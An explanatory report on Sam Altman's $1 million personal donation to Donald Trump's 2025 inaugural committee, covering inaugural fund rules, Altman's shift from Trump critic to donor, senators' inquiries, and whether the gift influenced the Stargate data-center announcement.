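# Sam Altman's $1 million gift to Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration

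## What did Altman give, and what is an inaugural fund?

On December 13, 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave $1 million of his own money to the committee raising funds for Donald Trump's second presidential inauguration. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and is one of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The gift drew notice because Altman had compared Trump's rhetoric to Hitler's in 2016, and because he stood with Trump at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, to announce Stargate, a data-center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The gift is well documented, but commentators have connected it to these events in different ways.

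### The gift

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the news on Friday, December 13. *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country into the age of AI'* (2024), an Associated Press story published by Fortune that afternoon, said Altman planned to give. It quoted his one-sentence statement that Trump "will lead our country into the age of AI" and that Altman was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead."

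The money arrived the same day. Inaugural committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that also receives campaigns' reports. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) lists $1,000,000 from Samuel Harris Altman, received on December 13, and shows no refund. Other donors took longer to pay after their announcements. Meta said on December 12 that it had donated $1 million, but the filing shows the money arriving on December 30. Amazon, which had also announced a plan to give, paid on December 23.

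Fortune's headline mistakenly named OpenAI as the giver. The filing is in alphabetical order and has no entry where OpenAI would appear. The money was Altman's own, but a company spokesperson confirmed the gift and Altman's statement about it concerned national AI policy, so the fact that he gave personally does not establish whose interests he had in mind.

### How an inaugural committee works

An inaugural committee is a private body that a president-elect appoints to raise money for the events around the swearing-in. According to the FEC's *Funding inaugural committee activities*, a joint committee of Congress plans and finances the ceremony at the Capitol and the luncheon that follows, while the inaugural committee covers the other events, including the parade, galas and balls. Congress may appropriate money for the inauguration, but only for the cost of municipal services, so the inaugural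 committee depends on donors.

Under section 510 of title 36 of the United States Code, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *36 USC 510*, a committee legally counts as the Inaugural Committee only if it agrees to disclose its donations and refuse certain donors. In return, it receives special privileges in the District of Columbia from five days before the ceremony until four days after it. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act introduced this condition in 2002. Before then, according to a 2004 FEC rulemaking paper, inaugural committees did not have to disclose anything and could take money from foreign nationals.

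According to FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, individuals, companies and labor unions may donate any amount, but foreign nationals may not donate. FEC's *Presidential transition and inauguration expenses* (2021), the agency's advice to campaign treasurers, describes the ban on foreign money as the only restriction on donations. The inaugural committee must register by letter within 15 days of its appointment. Within 90 days of the ceremony, it must file Form 13, which lists the name and address of everyone whose gifts total $200 or more, with the amounts and dates.

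Even that ban allows an American subsidiary of a foreign company to give. The largest donor in 2025, the poultry producer Pilgrim's Pride, is a subsidiary of a Brazilian company. The committee said in a note attached to its filing that it had safeguards to ensure that such donors were permissible and used permissible funds.

A president-elect can voluntarily set stricter terms. In 2009, Barack Obama refused money from corporations and lobbyists and took no more than $50,000 from any individual, according to Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen in *Ahead of Monday's FEC Disclosures*. Holman adds that most of Obama's disclosed total came through fundraisers who bundled other people's gifts. George W. Bush capped gifts at $250,000, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump's Second Inauguration*. Trump set no limit in 2017 or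 2025.

An inaugural committee must disclose its donations but not its spending. The deadline for the January 20 ceremony was April 20, and Trump's committee filed that day. Until then, the public knew of a gift only if the donor or a reporter had revealed it, as happened with Altman's. Companies that employ registered lobbyists must also list inaugural gifts on a half-yearly lobbying form, but this rule doesn't apply to an executive who is not a lobbyist and gives his own money.

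The committee's spending is mostly undisclosed, so the amount and date of Altman's gift are known but not what it paid for. *Trump raised $239 million for inauguration, more than doubling his own record*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald, notes that the committee need not tell the FEC how it used the money, and that no inauguration has ever cost close to a quarter of a billion dollars. Business Standard adds that the committee must file a tax return with the Internal Revenue Service showing its spending and remaining balance, but not until 2026; Holman calls the information in such returns very general. Trump's allies have said that the surplus will go to his other projects, chiefly the nonprofit that is to build his presidential library.

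Members of Congress have tried to change this. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon reintroduced the Inaugural Fund Integrity Act shortly before the 2025 ceremony, and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the Inaugural Committee Transparency Act. Similar bills had failed in earlier sessions.

### How it differs from campaign money

In the 2024 election cycle, an individual could give a presidential candidate's campaign up to $3,300 for the primary and another $3,300 for the general election. Companies could not give to the campaign at all. Altman's $1 million inaugural gift was about 150 times the $6,600 he could have given Trump's campaign over the cycle.

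Large political gifts therefore usually go to super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Lubin reported in The Independent (*Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*) that more than a dozen wealthy donors each gave at least $1 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC allied with Trump, in late 2024 and 2025. A super PAC must report both what it receives and what it spends, and its spending must be independent of the candidate.

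An inaugural fund, like a super PAC, can accept donations of any size, but it is not separate from the politician it supports. The election winner has just appointed the committee that receives the money, and that committee discloses less than a campaign or a super PAC does. Inaugural donations also come after the election. Trump had already won by December 13, so Altman's $1 million could not affect who became president, and it is weak evidence that he wanted Trump to win. A gift at that stage can honor the office or build goodwill with the person about to hold it.

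A donor can have both motives, and the record of a gift rarely distinguishes between them. AT&T gave $4.6 million to Obama's 2013 inauguration and nearly $2.1 million in cash and services to Trump's in 2017. A spokesman described the second gift as part of a long custom of supporting inaugurations. At the time of the Reuters report in Fortune (2017), the company was also seeking the Trump administration's approval to acquire Time Warner.

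The 2025 committee offered donors benefits in exchange for their gifts. Holman describes tiered packages, with the top tier for people who gave $1 million or raised $2 million from others. That tier included a reception with incoming cabinet members and a dinner with Vice President-elect JD Vance. Donors could also attend a candlelight dinner with Trump, which Holman lists as open from $250,000 and the Campaign Legal Center describes as an offer to million-dollar donors. Altman's gift met either threshold. These events offered donors a chance to be heard by officials, but that doesn't mean they would get the decisions they wanted.

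The size of Altman's gift shows which invitations he qualified for, but it isn't evidence that he used them. By January 9 the events were full, and Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that some people who had given more than $1 million were on waiting lists. Severe cold then led the committee to cancel some events and move others indoors.

### The size of the fund

Published totals differ because the committee filed twice. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's original report of April 20, 2025, listed $245.3 million in donations accepted and $239.0 million after refunds, the figure most news stories used. The amended report of July 31 raised the amount accepted to $246,810,420. Refunds stayed at $6,230,697, leaving a net $240,579,723, which the watchdog group CREW rounds to $241 million. Altman's $1 million is about 0.4% of any of these totals.

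Trump's first inaugural committee raised $106.8 million in 2017, and Joe Biden's raised $61.8 million in 2021, when the pandemic had cut back the festivities, according to FEC figures reported by Quartz. The 2025 net total was about two and a quarter times Trump's 2017 total and nearly four times Biden's. A $1 million gift would have matched those of Biden's largest donors, a handful of companies including Pfizer and Qualcomm, but in 2025 Altman was one of many donors at that level.

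Published counts disagree on how many donors gave $1 million or more. American Democracy Minute's *61 Individual and Corporate Donors Gave $1M or More to Trump's Inaugural* (2025) puts the number at 61, while the New York Times counted about 140. The amended filing fits the Times count better. Pages 3 to 25, 111 to 122 and 178 to 226 make up roughly a quarter of its list of donations and contain 41 donors of $1 million or more. At that rate, the whole list would include around 160. This is a projection from part of an alphabetical list, not a full count, but it is hard to reconcile with 61.

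If the Times's count is about right, donors who gave at least $1 million, as Altman did, supplied well over half of the fund. Several gave much more, including Pilgrim's Pride ($5 million), the cryptocurrency company Ripple (almost $4.9 million), and the investment banker Warren Stephens ($4 million).

### The other technology donors

A million dollars was close to a standard gift from large technology companies and their chiefs. The table compares Altman's gift with eight others. Google's amount comes from Entrepreneur's *President Donald Trump Raised a Record $239 Million for His Inauguration* (2025), the amount for Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, comes from The Daily Beast, and the rest come from the amended filing.

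| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Date received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Personal | $1,000,000 | December 13, 2024 |
| Perplexity | Company | $1,000,000 | December 13, 2024 |
| Amazon | Company | $1,000,000 | December 23, 2024 |
| Meta | Company | $1,000,000 | December 30, 2024 |
| Nvidia | Company | $1,000,000 | January 13, 2025 |
| Google | Company | $1,000,000 | – |
| Tim Cook (Apple) | Personal | $1,000,000 | – |
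| Microsoft | Company | $750,000 | January 13 and 28, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Company | $50,000 | January 8, 2025 |

Accounts of these gifts often mix up personal and corporate donations. Holman's list of million-dollar donors, for instance, includes Altman, Cook, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but only Altman and Cook gave personally. The filing records the other two gifts under the names of Amazon and Meta.

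The filing lists two gifts from Microsoft that total $750,000. The company gave $500,000 one week before the inauguration and $250,000 eight days after it. The filing also lists $1 million each from Micron and Applied Materials, chip makers that are less well known to the public but gave as much as the famous names.

Oklo, a nuclear-power company whose board Altman chaired at the time, gave the inaugural fund $250,000 on December 23. That was the company's money, so it isn't part of Altman's total, but it would count among gifts from organizations he helped lead.

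Donations varied across the frontier labs. Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, gave at the million-dollar level. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI and was then a leading adviser to Trump, gave nothing to the fund, and neither did any of his companies. However, the Times found that three technology investors who are friends of his gave $1 million each. Anthropic gave $50,000, the minimum for the committee's donor packages.

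## How did a critic of Trump become a donor?

In June 2016, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and OpenAI was a young nonprofit lab he had helped found. That month he wrote a blog post urging Republicans to speak out against Trump, who was about to become their nominee. When reporters later recalled that Altman had compared Trump to Hitler, they were referring to this post, which was more mixed than the comparison suggests.

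### The case against Trump in 2016

Altman began by conceding that "Trump is right about some big things." He agreed that the system was failing many Americans, that the economy was growing too slowly, that the country was "drowning in political correctness," and that broken campaign finance laws had produced "a class of ineffective career politicians." He added that Trump might even be right about free trade and that Trump's supporters were "not dumb." Mic's *A Tech Luminary Nails Why You Should Speak Out Against Trump* reprinted the text in full.

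Altman objected to Trump's remedies. He wrote that Trump had no serious plan to restore economic growth or make major investments in research and technology, and was hiding this by stirring up hatred of outsiders. Altman thought this was worse than an ordinary policy mistake, and called Trump "irresponsible in the way dictators are." As examples, he cited Trump's attack on a judge of Mexican descent, proposal to ban Muslims from entering the country, and description of supporters who had beaten a homeless Hispanic man as "very passionate."

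Altman drew the comparison with Nazi Germany twice. He wrote that anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s would find it "chilling to watch Trump in action." He then used Hitler's idea of the Big Lie, a falsehood so large and so often repeated that people come to believe it. He argued that Trump's Big Lie was that keeping outsiders away would make America great. So the comparison was about Trump's methods of persuasion, and Altman also accused Hillary Clinton of a Big Lie, that the country had no big problem.

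Altman knew the post might have consequences for him. "I'll feel bad if I end up hurting Y Combinator," he wrote. He added that business people could reasonably stay neutral in an ordinary election, but he did not consider this one ordinary.

By October he had dropped the concessions. He called Trump "unfit to be President" and a threat to national security on Twitter (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Silicon Valley Torn Over Investor Peter Thiel's Support of Donald Trump*). He also announced a "new project to stop Trump" (Grebey, *Sam Altman's Got a "New Project to Stop Trump"*). He endorsed Clinton in a blog post, *The 2016 Election*, his first endorsement of a presidential candidate. He explained in the post that his godson's father, who was born in Mexico and feared deportation, had persuaded him at the start of the year to work on the election.

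In the same post, Altman defended Peter Thiel, an investor who had spoken at the Republican convention and, according to the New York Times, given $1.25 million to help Trump. Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator, and some people in the industry wanted the firm to remove him. Altman wrote that firing someone for backing a major party's nominee would be unprecedented and "a dangerous path to start down," though he would drop Thiel if Thiel said some of the things Trump said. Project Include, a group that promotes diversity in technology companies, cut its ties with Y Combinator because it kept Thiel.

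### Protest and listening in 2017

Altman wrote his harshest essay about Trump, *Time to Take a Stand*, the day after Trump's January 2017 order restricting travel from several mostly Muslim countries. He called the order "tantamount to a Muslim ban" and asked the heads of technology companies to object "clearly and unequivocally," though he granted that there was "some business risk in doing so." He warned that people involved in the administration would spend the rest of their lives explaining why they had been complicit. He also advised readers to write down in advance which actions by Trump would cross a line for them, because gradual escalation makes it easy for the definition of "acceptable" to shift.

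Meanwhile, Altman set out to interview 100 Trump voters, some online and others in central California, Texas and his home state of Missouri. People in Silicon Valley told him that such voters were racist and "beyond help," he recalled in CNN's *Tech execs try listening tours of Trump voters* (2017). He published the voters' answers in *What I Heard From Trump Supporters*. He found something to like in all but three of the voters, but he most wanted to learn what would convince them not to vote for Trump again. The quotation he chose as a summary began "You all can defeat Trump next time."

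Altman was milder in a talk in San Francisco that year. He said Trump was right that many Americans had been left behind and that the technology industry was partly responsible, but wrong about the solution. He added that everyone should "root for" Trump's success and try to change his mind, according to Axios' *What Y Combinator chief thinks of Trump, AI and startups* (2017). He was glad that Musk was on Trump's council of chief executives, but said of joining it, "I don't think I could stomach it myself."

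### A Democratic donor

For years Altman donated in line with these views. He gave more than $700,000 in 2020, according to The Daily Dot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only donated to two senators in 2023*, mostly to a super PAC for Senate Democrats, another liberal group and Joe Biden's campaign fund. Before donating to Biden, he had given to five of Biden's rivals for the nomination, including Kamala Harris, Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren. His federal political donations totaled about $224,000 in 2022 and just under $300,000 in 2023. The 2023 total included two $100,000 donations to the Biden Victory Fund on June 14, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has donated $200,000 to Biden campaign*.

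The Daily Dot found that through 2023, Altman had made only three gifts to candidates who were not Democrats, and only one, $2,700 in 2018, went to a Republican. It also noted that the only two members of Congress who received money from him in 2023, Maria Cantwell and Kyrsten Sinema, were both active on AI legislation.

In October 2024, a month before the election, Altman gave $3,300 each to the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025). He was therefore giving to Republicans before he knew who would win. Both senators became central to a fight over state AI laws, but not until the following year, so he can't have been paying for their part in it. Altman neither gave to nor endorsed any presidential candidate in 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported in a July 2025 article that To Vima republished.

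### The turn toward Trump

Altman's public tone had already softened by then. After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, he asked Americans to "turn down the rhetoric" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI CEO tells Americans to 'turn down the rhetoric'*). The day after the election, he posted that the United States must keep its lead in AI "with democratic values."

On December 1 Altman went further. He told Fox Business that AI needs "massive amounts of infrastructure: power, computer chips, data centers," and said, "I believe President-elect Trump will be very good at that." Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*, read the interview as a declaration of support, though Altman expressed confidence in Trump on only one area of policy and did not address his character. He made the inaugural gift twelve days later. In a Bloomberg interview that Fortune (2025)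 covered in early January, Altman said AI was at a juncture that must "transcend any political issues," without saying that he had been wrong about Trump.

Altman described his change of view in a post on X on January 22, 2025, forty days after the gift and one day after he appeared with Trump at the White House. He wrote that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him." He added, "I wish I had done more of my own thinking," and said he had fallen into "the npc trap." An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game character controlled by software, and the term is slang for someone who repeats received opinions. Altman wrote that he would not agree with Trump on everything but thought Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways!"

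The post was a reply in a quarrel with Musk, which Nolan (2025) describes in *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump*. Musk had attacked Stargate and then recirculated Altman's old remarks. In one, Altman called Trump "terrible," according to The Advocate. In another, he praised the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman for helping to prevent Trump's re-election in 2020. Altman therefore had an immediate reason to disown these remarks, whether or not his view of Trump had changed.

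Altman kept some ties to the Democrats. In March 2025 he arranged a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a critic of Trump, with tickets from $1,000 to $22,000. It was his first fundraiser for a Democrat since 2022, according to The Information. One Trump associate called the fundraiser a "stab in the back," according to the Washington Examiner's *White House seethes over 'stab in the back'*. On July 4 Altman said that the Democratic Party had moved away from him and that he was "politically homeless."

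His later gifts fit that description fairly well. A San Francisco Chronicle analysis, summarized in 星島日報's *AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足* (2026), counted eight gifts from him totaling $31,100 in the 2025–26 cycle. Democrats received $17,100 and Republicans $14,000. The largest gift was $7,000 for Warner. Massoglia names four Republicans who received the legal maximum from him in 2025, and four gifts at that year's limit of $3,500 would account for the entire Republican sum.

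### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that Altman changed his mind, as he said he did. The record supports this more than his critics usually acknowledge. In 2016 he granted that Trump was right about slow growth but complained, among other things, that Trump had no plan to invest in technology. If he came to believe by late 2024 that Trump would build power plants and data centers, he had less reason for that complaint. He also told associates that he regretted his earlier harshness, according to the Journal's article in To Vima, and said he could imagine voting Republican.

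But the rest of Altman's 2016 case against Trump had little to do with growth. It concerned demagoguery, contempt for the Constitution and the safety of immigrants, and Altman did not specifically withdraw any of those charges in his January post. His account of his error is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote and did at the time. He was doing a good deal of his own thinking when he opened his attack on Trump with a defense of Trump's voters, kept Thiel on against the wishes of many peers and then interviewed 100 Trump supporters. Altman may have changed his mind privately before December 13, but his public statements up to then supported only the much smaller claim that Trump would be good for AI infrastructure, though that would have been reason enough to give.

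Altman was also moving away from the Democrats because Biden had disappointed him. According to the Journal, Altman thought the roughly $50 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act was laughably small, and Biden's limits on chip exports thwarted his efforts to build AI infrastructure in the Middle East. In February 2025, he called the new administration a "breath of fresh air" and criticized Biden's as unfriendly to technology and business (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman credits Trump for 'vibe shift' in Silicon Valley*).

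The dates weaken this account somewhat. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, and Altman had warned officials even earlier that Biden's pandemic stimulus would cause inflation, yet he gave Biden's campaign $200,000 in June 2023. The export limits are a better explanation, because they hindered something he was trying to build. Disappointment could explain why Altman stopped giving in the 2024 presidential race, but it doesn't explain why he then gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, or why he was raising money for a Democratic senator three months later.

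Fear of Musk might explain the urgency. Musk had cofounded OpenAI, left it, started the rival xAI and sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission. The suit sought to shut the company down, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman now backs Donald Trump*. After the election Musk was at Trump's side, and the Journal reported that his position kept Altman out of meetings at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Altman therefore had good reason to show Trump goodwill, especially since his old criticisms of Trump were so easy to find. The Associated Press story in Fortune on the gift quoted Altman as "not that worried" about Musk's influence, though he could hardly have said anything else in public.

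Musk cannot have started the process, though. The Journal dates OpenAI's courtship of Trump to the spring of 2024, months before the election brought Musk into the president-elect's circle, and describes it as part of an effort to reach both parties. Musk had also given hundreds of millions of dollars to help elect Trump, so Altman could not have outbid him with $1 million. The Warner fundraiser also fits this theory poorly, because Altman held it while Musk was still in the White House, and it gave Musk new evidence of disloyalty. The rivalry is a better explanation for the January 22 post than for the gift.

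The remaining explanation, OpenAI's need for electricity, chips and permits, fits the most evidence. In June 2024, according to the Journal, company executives met Trump in Las Vegas, showed him an unreleased video generator and argued that beating China would take public investment in AI infrastructure and fewer local and environmental hurdles to building it. Altman's remarks in December were about the same subject, and much of his giving to Congress since 2023 had gone to lawmakers of either party involved in AI policy. This explanation also fits the Warner event, since Warner both promoted investment in AI and wanted to regulate it. It accounts for the contrast with 2016 as well, when Altman ran a firm that needed little from Washington.

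Business need explains Altman's choice of words less well. A company that wants permits can congratulate the winner, pay for a ball and talk about power lines without its chief executive calling the president "incredible" or apologizing for having opposed him. Business need also doesn't show what Altman privately believed, because a sincere convert and a reluctant one would have had the same reason to seek Trump's favor. In January 2017 Altman told other executives that opposing Trump carried a business risk and that they should accept it, but by December 2024 he was running a company with far more to lose.

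## Did the gift buy influence or lead to Stargate?

On January 17, 2025, three days before the inauguration, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet wrote to Altman about his gift. They sent similar letters to the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Uber. The senators suspected the donors of trying to buy favor with Trump, and the Stargate announcement four days later made that suspicion easier to believe.

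### The senators' letter

In the letters (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), the senators said they feared the donors were trying to "avoid scrutiny, limit regulation, and buy favor." They told Altman that he had a direct interest in favors because two federal agencies were investigating OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, was examining harm to consumers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The senators based their concern on the gifts, the open investigations and the donors' interest in ending them, and didn't allege that anyone had promised Altman anything.

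The senators asked when, why and in what circumstances the company had decided to give, and who had made the choice. They also asked whether the board had approved it, whether the company had told shareholders, and whether company officials had discussed the donation with Trump's transition team or associates. They wanted answers by January 31, though Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* gave the deadline as January 25.

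Altman posted the letter on X the same day and wrote, "Funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats." He added that the gift was personal and that the questions confused him because "my company did not make a decision," according to The Hill's *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation*.

Altman was right that the questions fitted him badly. The senators acknowledged that he had given his own money, but asked him the same questions about boards and shareholders that they asked Amazon. He could still have explained why he gave the money and, as a company official himself, said whether he had discussed the gift with Trump's team. OpenAI had not treated the gift as purely private either. Its spokesperson had confirmed it in December, and a spokesperson now defended it to Axios, saying that Altman looked forward to working with Trump and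 his administration. It is unclear whether Altman ever answered the senators formally.

Altman's complaint about a double standard is partly fair. His gifts to Biden's campaign fund in June 2023 drew no such letter. The FTC began investigating OpenAI a month later, so those gifts didn't prevent an investigation. In January 2025, however, the senators were looking at seven companies under federal scrutiny, and in each case the company or its chief had given to the incoming president.

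### The two investigations

In July 2023, the FTC demanded information from OpenAI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The agency asked whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices, and whether it had deceived people about risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations.

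The SEC's investigation concerned Altman more directly. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him within two weeks. The SEC subpoenaed the company in December and examined his internal communications, according to PYMNTS. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by OODA Loop, some people familiar with the case considered the investigation a predictable response to the board's statement, and one said the SEC had not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading. The senators' phrase, "an SEC investigation for misleading investors," therefore made the case sound more settled than it was.

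About six months into Trump's term, Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement* still listed both investigations as open. By then, the administration had dropped or halted 47 of at least 142 federal cases and investigations involving technology companies. If Altman was hoping for quick relief, he had not received it, although many others had. The two investigations' later status is unclear.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered OpenAI and six other chatbot makers, including Musk's xAI, to provide information about how their products affect children, Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, according to the FTC. The agency was gathering information for a study and accused no one of breaking the law, so the orders are only modest evidence against favoritism. Officials who don't answer to Trump also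 scrutinized OpenAI. Several states subpoenaed it over the safety of its users as it prepared to sell stock to the public in 2026, Condon reported for the Associated Press.

### How Stargate reached the White House

The senators' letter did not mention Stargate, which was still secret. Altman had discussed it with Trump by telephone the day before they wrote.

The project was much older than the gift. Altman first raised it with OpenAI's board in 2023 as a way to greatly increase the company's computing power, according to a February 2025 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. He asked Microsoft to invest more than $100 billion, but Microsoft balked after the board briefly removed him. He then partnered with SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate run by Masayoshi Son, and Oracle, the software company cofounded by Larry Ellison. Oracle had been working on a data center in Texas when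 Musk's xAI pulled out. OpenAI took xAI's place, and the Texas project became the foundation of Stargate.

OpenAI had a pressing commercial need for Stargate's data centers, and would have had it whoever won the election. In late 2024, Microsoft was not giving OpenAI enough server capacity to stay ahead of its rivals, according to Holmes, Gardizy and Efrati in *Behind the OpenAI-Oracle Pact, an Elon Musk Threat Loomed*.

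Altman's approach to Trump's circle also began before the election. He relied on Ellison, Son and Doug Burgum, the North Dakota governor whom Trump later chose as interior secretary, according to Kang and Metz's New York Times report, *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*. Because of Musk's hostility, people close to Trump hesitated to pass on Altman's messages, and Altman's advisers told him to meet Trump's allies away from Mar-a-Lago.

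Altman tried several ways to get closer to Trump, and some failed. In December he approved a partnership with Anduril, a defense company whose cofounder Palmer Luckey was a prominent Trump supporter. He also unsuccessfully asked 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. had just joined, to invest in OpenAI. He got a meeting with Howard Lutnick, who was helping to lead the transition, and presented the data centers as a potential signature project for Trump. The Journal doesn't date the meeting, so it could have come before or after the gift. Its detailed article on the courtship doesn't mention the $1 million.

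In December Son played golf with Trump at Mar-a-Lago and announced that he would invest $100 billion in American infrastructure, without revealing OpenAI's part in the plan. On January 16 Ellison helped arrange the 25-minute call between Altman and Trump. According to Kang and Metz, Altman told Trump that the partners had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers and that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intelligence) during Trump's presidency. Trump, a former developer, asked many questions about construction.

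There was little sign of special treatment for Altman at the inauguration itself. Kang and Metz reported that he was in an overflow room while Musk and Zuckerberg sat on the dais. He may not have minded, since according to the Journal he told others that he wanted to avoid a public run-in with Musk. The size of a donor's gift did not determine the seating, because Musk had given the fund nothing.

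The next day the partners explained their plans more fully to Trump at the White House, and he told them he wanted to go ahead with the announcement. The Journal reported that he loved the figure of $500 billion, which the partners aimed to invest during his term. In front of reporters, Altman said, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President."

### Musk's attack and the money

Musk learned of the announcement shortly before it began and turned on a television in the White House complex to watch. He soon called the project "fake" on X and wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured." Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit "the first site already under way" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*). The White House press secretary said Americans should take the word of Trump and the executives.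 Trump said the criticism didn't bother him because Musk "hates one of the people in the deal."

Musk had a motive to attack his rival, but his doubts about the money had some basis. The Journal found that Stargate still needed outside funds and that key investors had not finalized their commitments when the partners announced the $500 billion. Altman's reply also weakens the idea that Trump made the project possible. The administration was two days old on January 22, so if work on the first site was already under way, it could hardly have depended on Trump's taking office.

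Stargate's initial equity investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to Fortune (2025). They promised $100 billion at first and planned to reach $500 billion over four years. None of the announced money was federal. At the launch, the government provided the setting, the president's endorsement and a public defense when Musk attacked. This support had some value to a venture still looking for investors, but it did not include a contract or a subsidy.

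By late 2026 Stargate had sites under construction but was well short of its full plan. In June, builders broke ground on a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). A New Mexico site was also under construction, with Oracle owning the chips and OpenAI using them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. In August, OpenAI leased a separate 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). However, a July assessment relayed by ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) said the venture faced serious risks and still had to prove it could deliver infrastructure on the promised scale.

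One of those risks is political, and Trump's goodwill offers limited protection from it. Candidates who favored restricting data centers won races in the November 2026 elections. OpenAI then began discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Within days of the vote, it also promised to change how it builds data centers, which *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) described as a compact with local communities.

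### Did the gift make a difference?

The case for a link rests mainly on timing. Altman made the gift on December 13, spoke to Trump 34 days later and stood beside him at the White House five days after that, where he publicly credited Trump with making Stargate possible. Altman had long criticized Trump but gained his attention within a few weeks, and the gift was one of the things that had changed.

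Altman's public thanks are weak evidence, however, because they were part of the presentation. Kang and Metz reported that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for a project that had been in the works for months. The gift can't have caused a plan that Altman had put to his board in 2023. At most, it could have affected Trump's willingness to listen and to host the announcement.

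Even that smaller effect is hard to find. So many donors gave at least $1 million that the gift did little to set Altman apart. He stood out because he had a $500 billion figure that Trump could announce on his first full day in office and two partners who had known Trump for years, and he would have had both without the gift.

Ellison gave far more than Altman. He contributed about $45 million to a nonprofit backing Trump's 2024 campaign, according to people familiar with the fundraising cited by the Wall Street Journal in June 2026. The nonprofit did not have to disclose the gift. Lake (2026), in *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group*, connects the gift with a run of good fortune for Oracle, including Stargate and a role in TikTok's American business, but says only that these events coincided. Ellison's gift makes Altman's look less important, but political money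 could still have helped Stargate through Ellison, who helped arrange the crucial call.

Tools for Humanity, the company behind Altman's eye-scanning device, also gave $5 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. days before the inauguration, according to *Don't Trust Trump?* (Claypool, 2026). So even if money won Altman a hearing, that wouldn't show that his smaller $1 million gift was responsible.

Musk's experience shows that even a large donor may have little control over what a president does. He spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's campaign, compared with Altman's $1 million gift, and gained extraordinary access. Yet Trump announced Stargate, a project of Musk's rival Altman, without warning Musk and then brushed off his objections.

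Altman clearly gained access to Trump: a call with the president-elect, a meeting at the White House and a place on stage at the Stargate announcement. As far as is known, he gained it through Ellison, Son and Lutnick. Reporting connects only one of Trump's decisions to these meetings, the decision to go ahead with the announcement, which he had his own reasons to want. It is plausible that the gift made it easier for Trump's allies to vouch for Altman, who had once called Trump unfit for office, but no published evidence establishes this.

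The gift might also have been defensive. Trump reportedly met with executives after the election to press them to give, and berated those who had not donated in the previous four years, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If failing to give carried a penalty, a donor could benefit just by avoiding it, and comparing what donors received would miss that benefit.

### What other donors gained

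Studying many donors could show whether inaugural gifts tend to benefit the companies that give them. A sound study would compare donors with similar companies that gave nothing, and check whether the donors won more contracts or whether agencies dropped more cases against them. The most widely reported figures come from Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, and don't include that comparison.

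Public Citizen tracks the investigations and lawsuits that Trump's administration inherited from Biden's. In April 2025, it found that the administration had dropped or paused cases against at least 17 corporations that had donated to the inauguration, Truthout reported. After the administration's first 100 days, the number was 21. According to In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose*, those companies had given a total of $18 million, and agencies had by then dropped or halted at least 126 of more than 500 inherited actions. After a year, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026) counted 159 canceled or frozen actions against 166 corporations, 31 of which had given to the inauguration or to Trump's White House ballroom.

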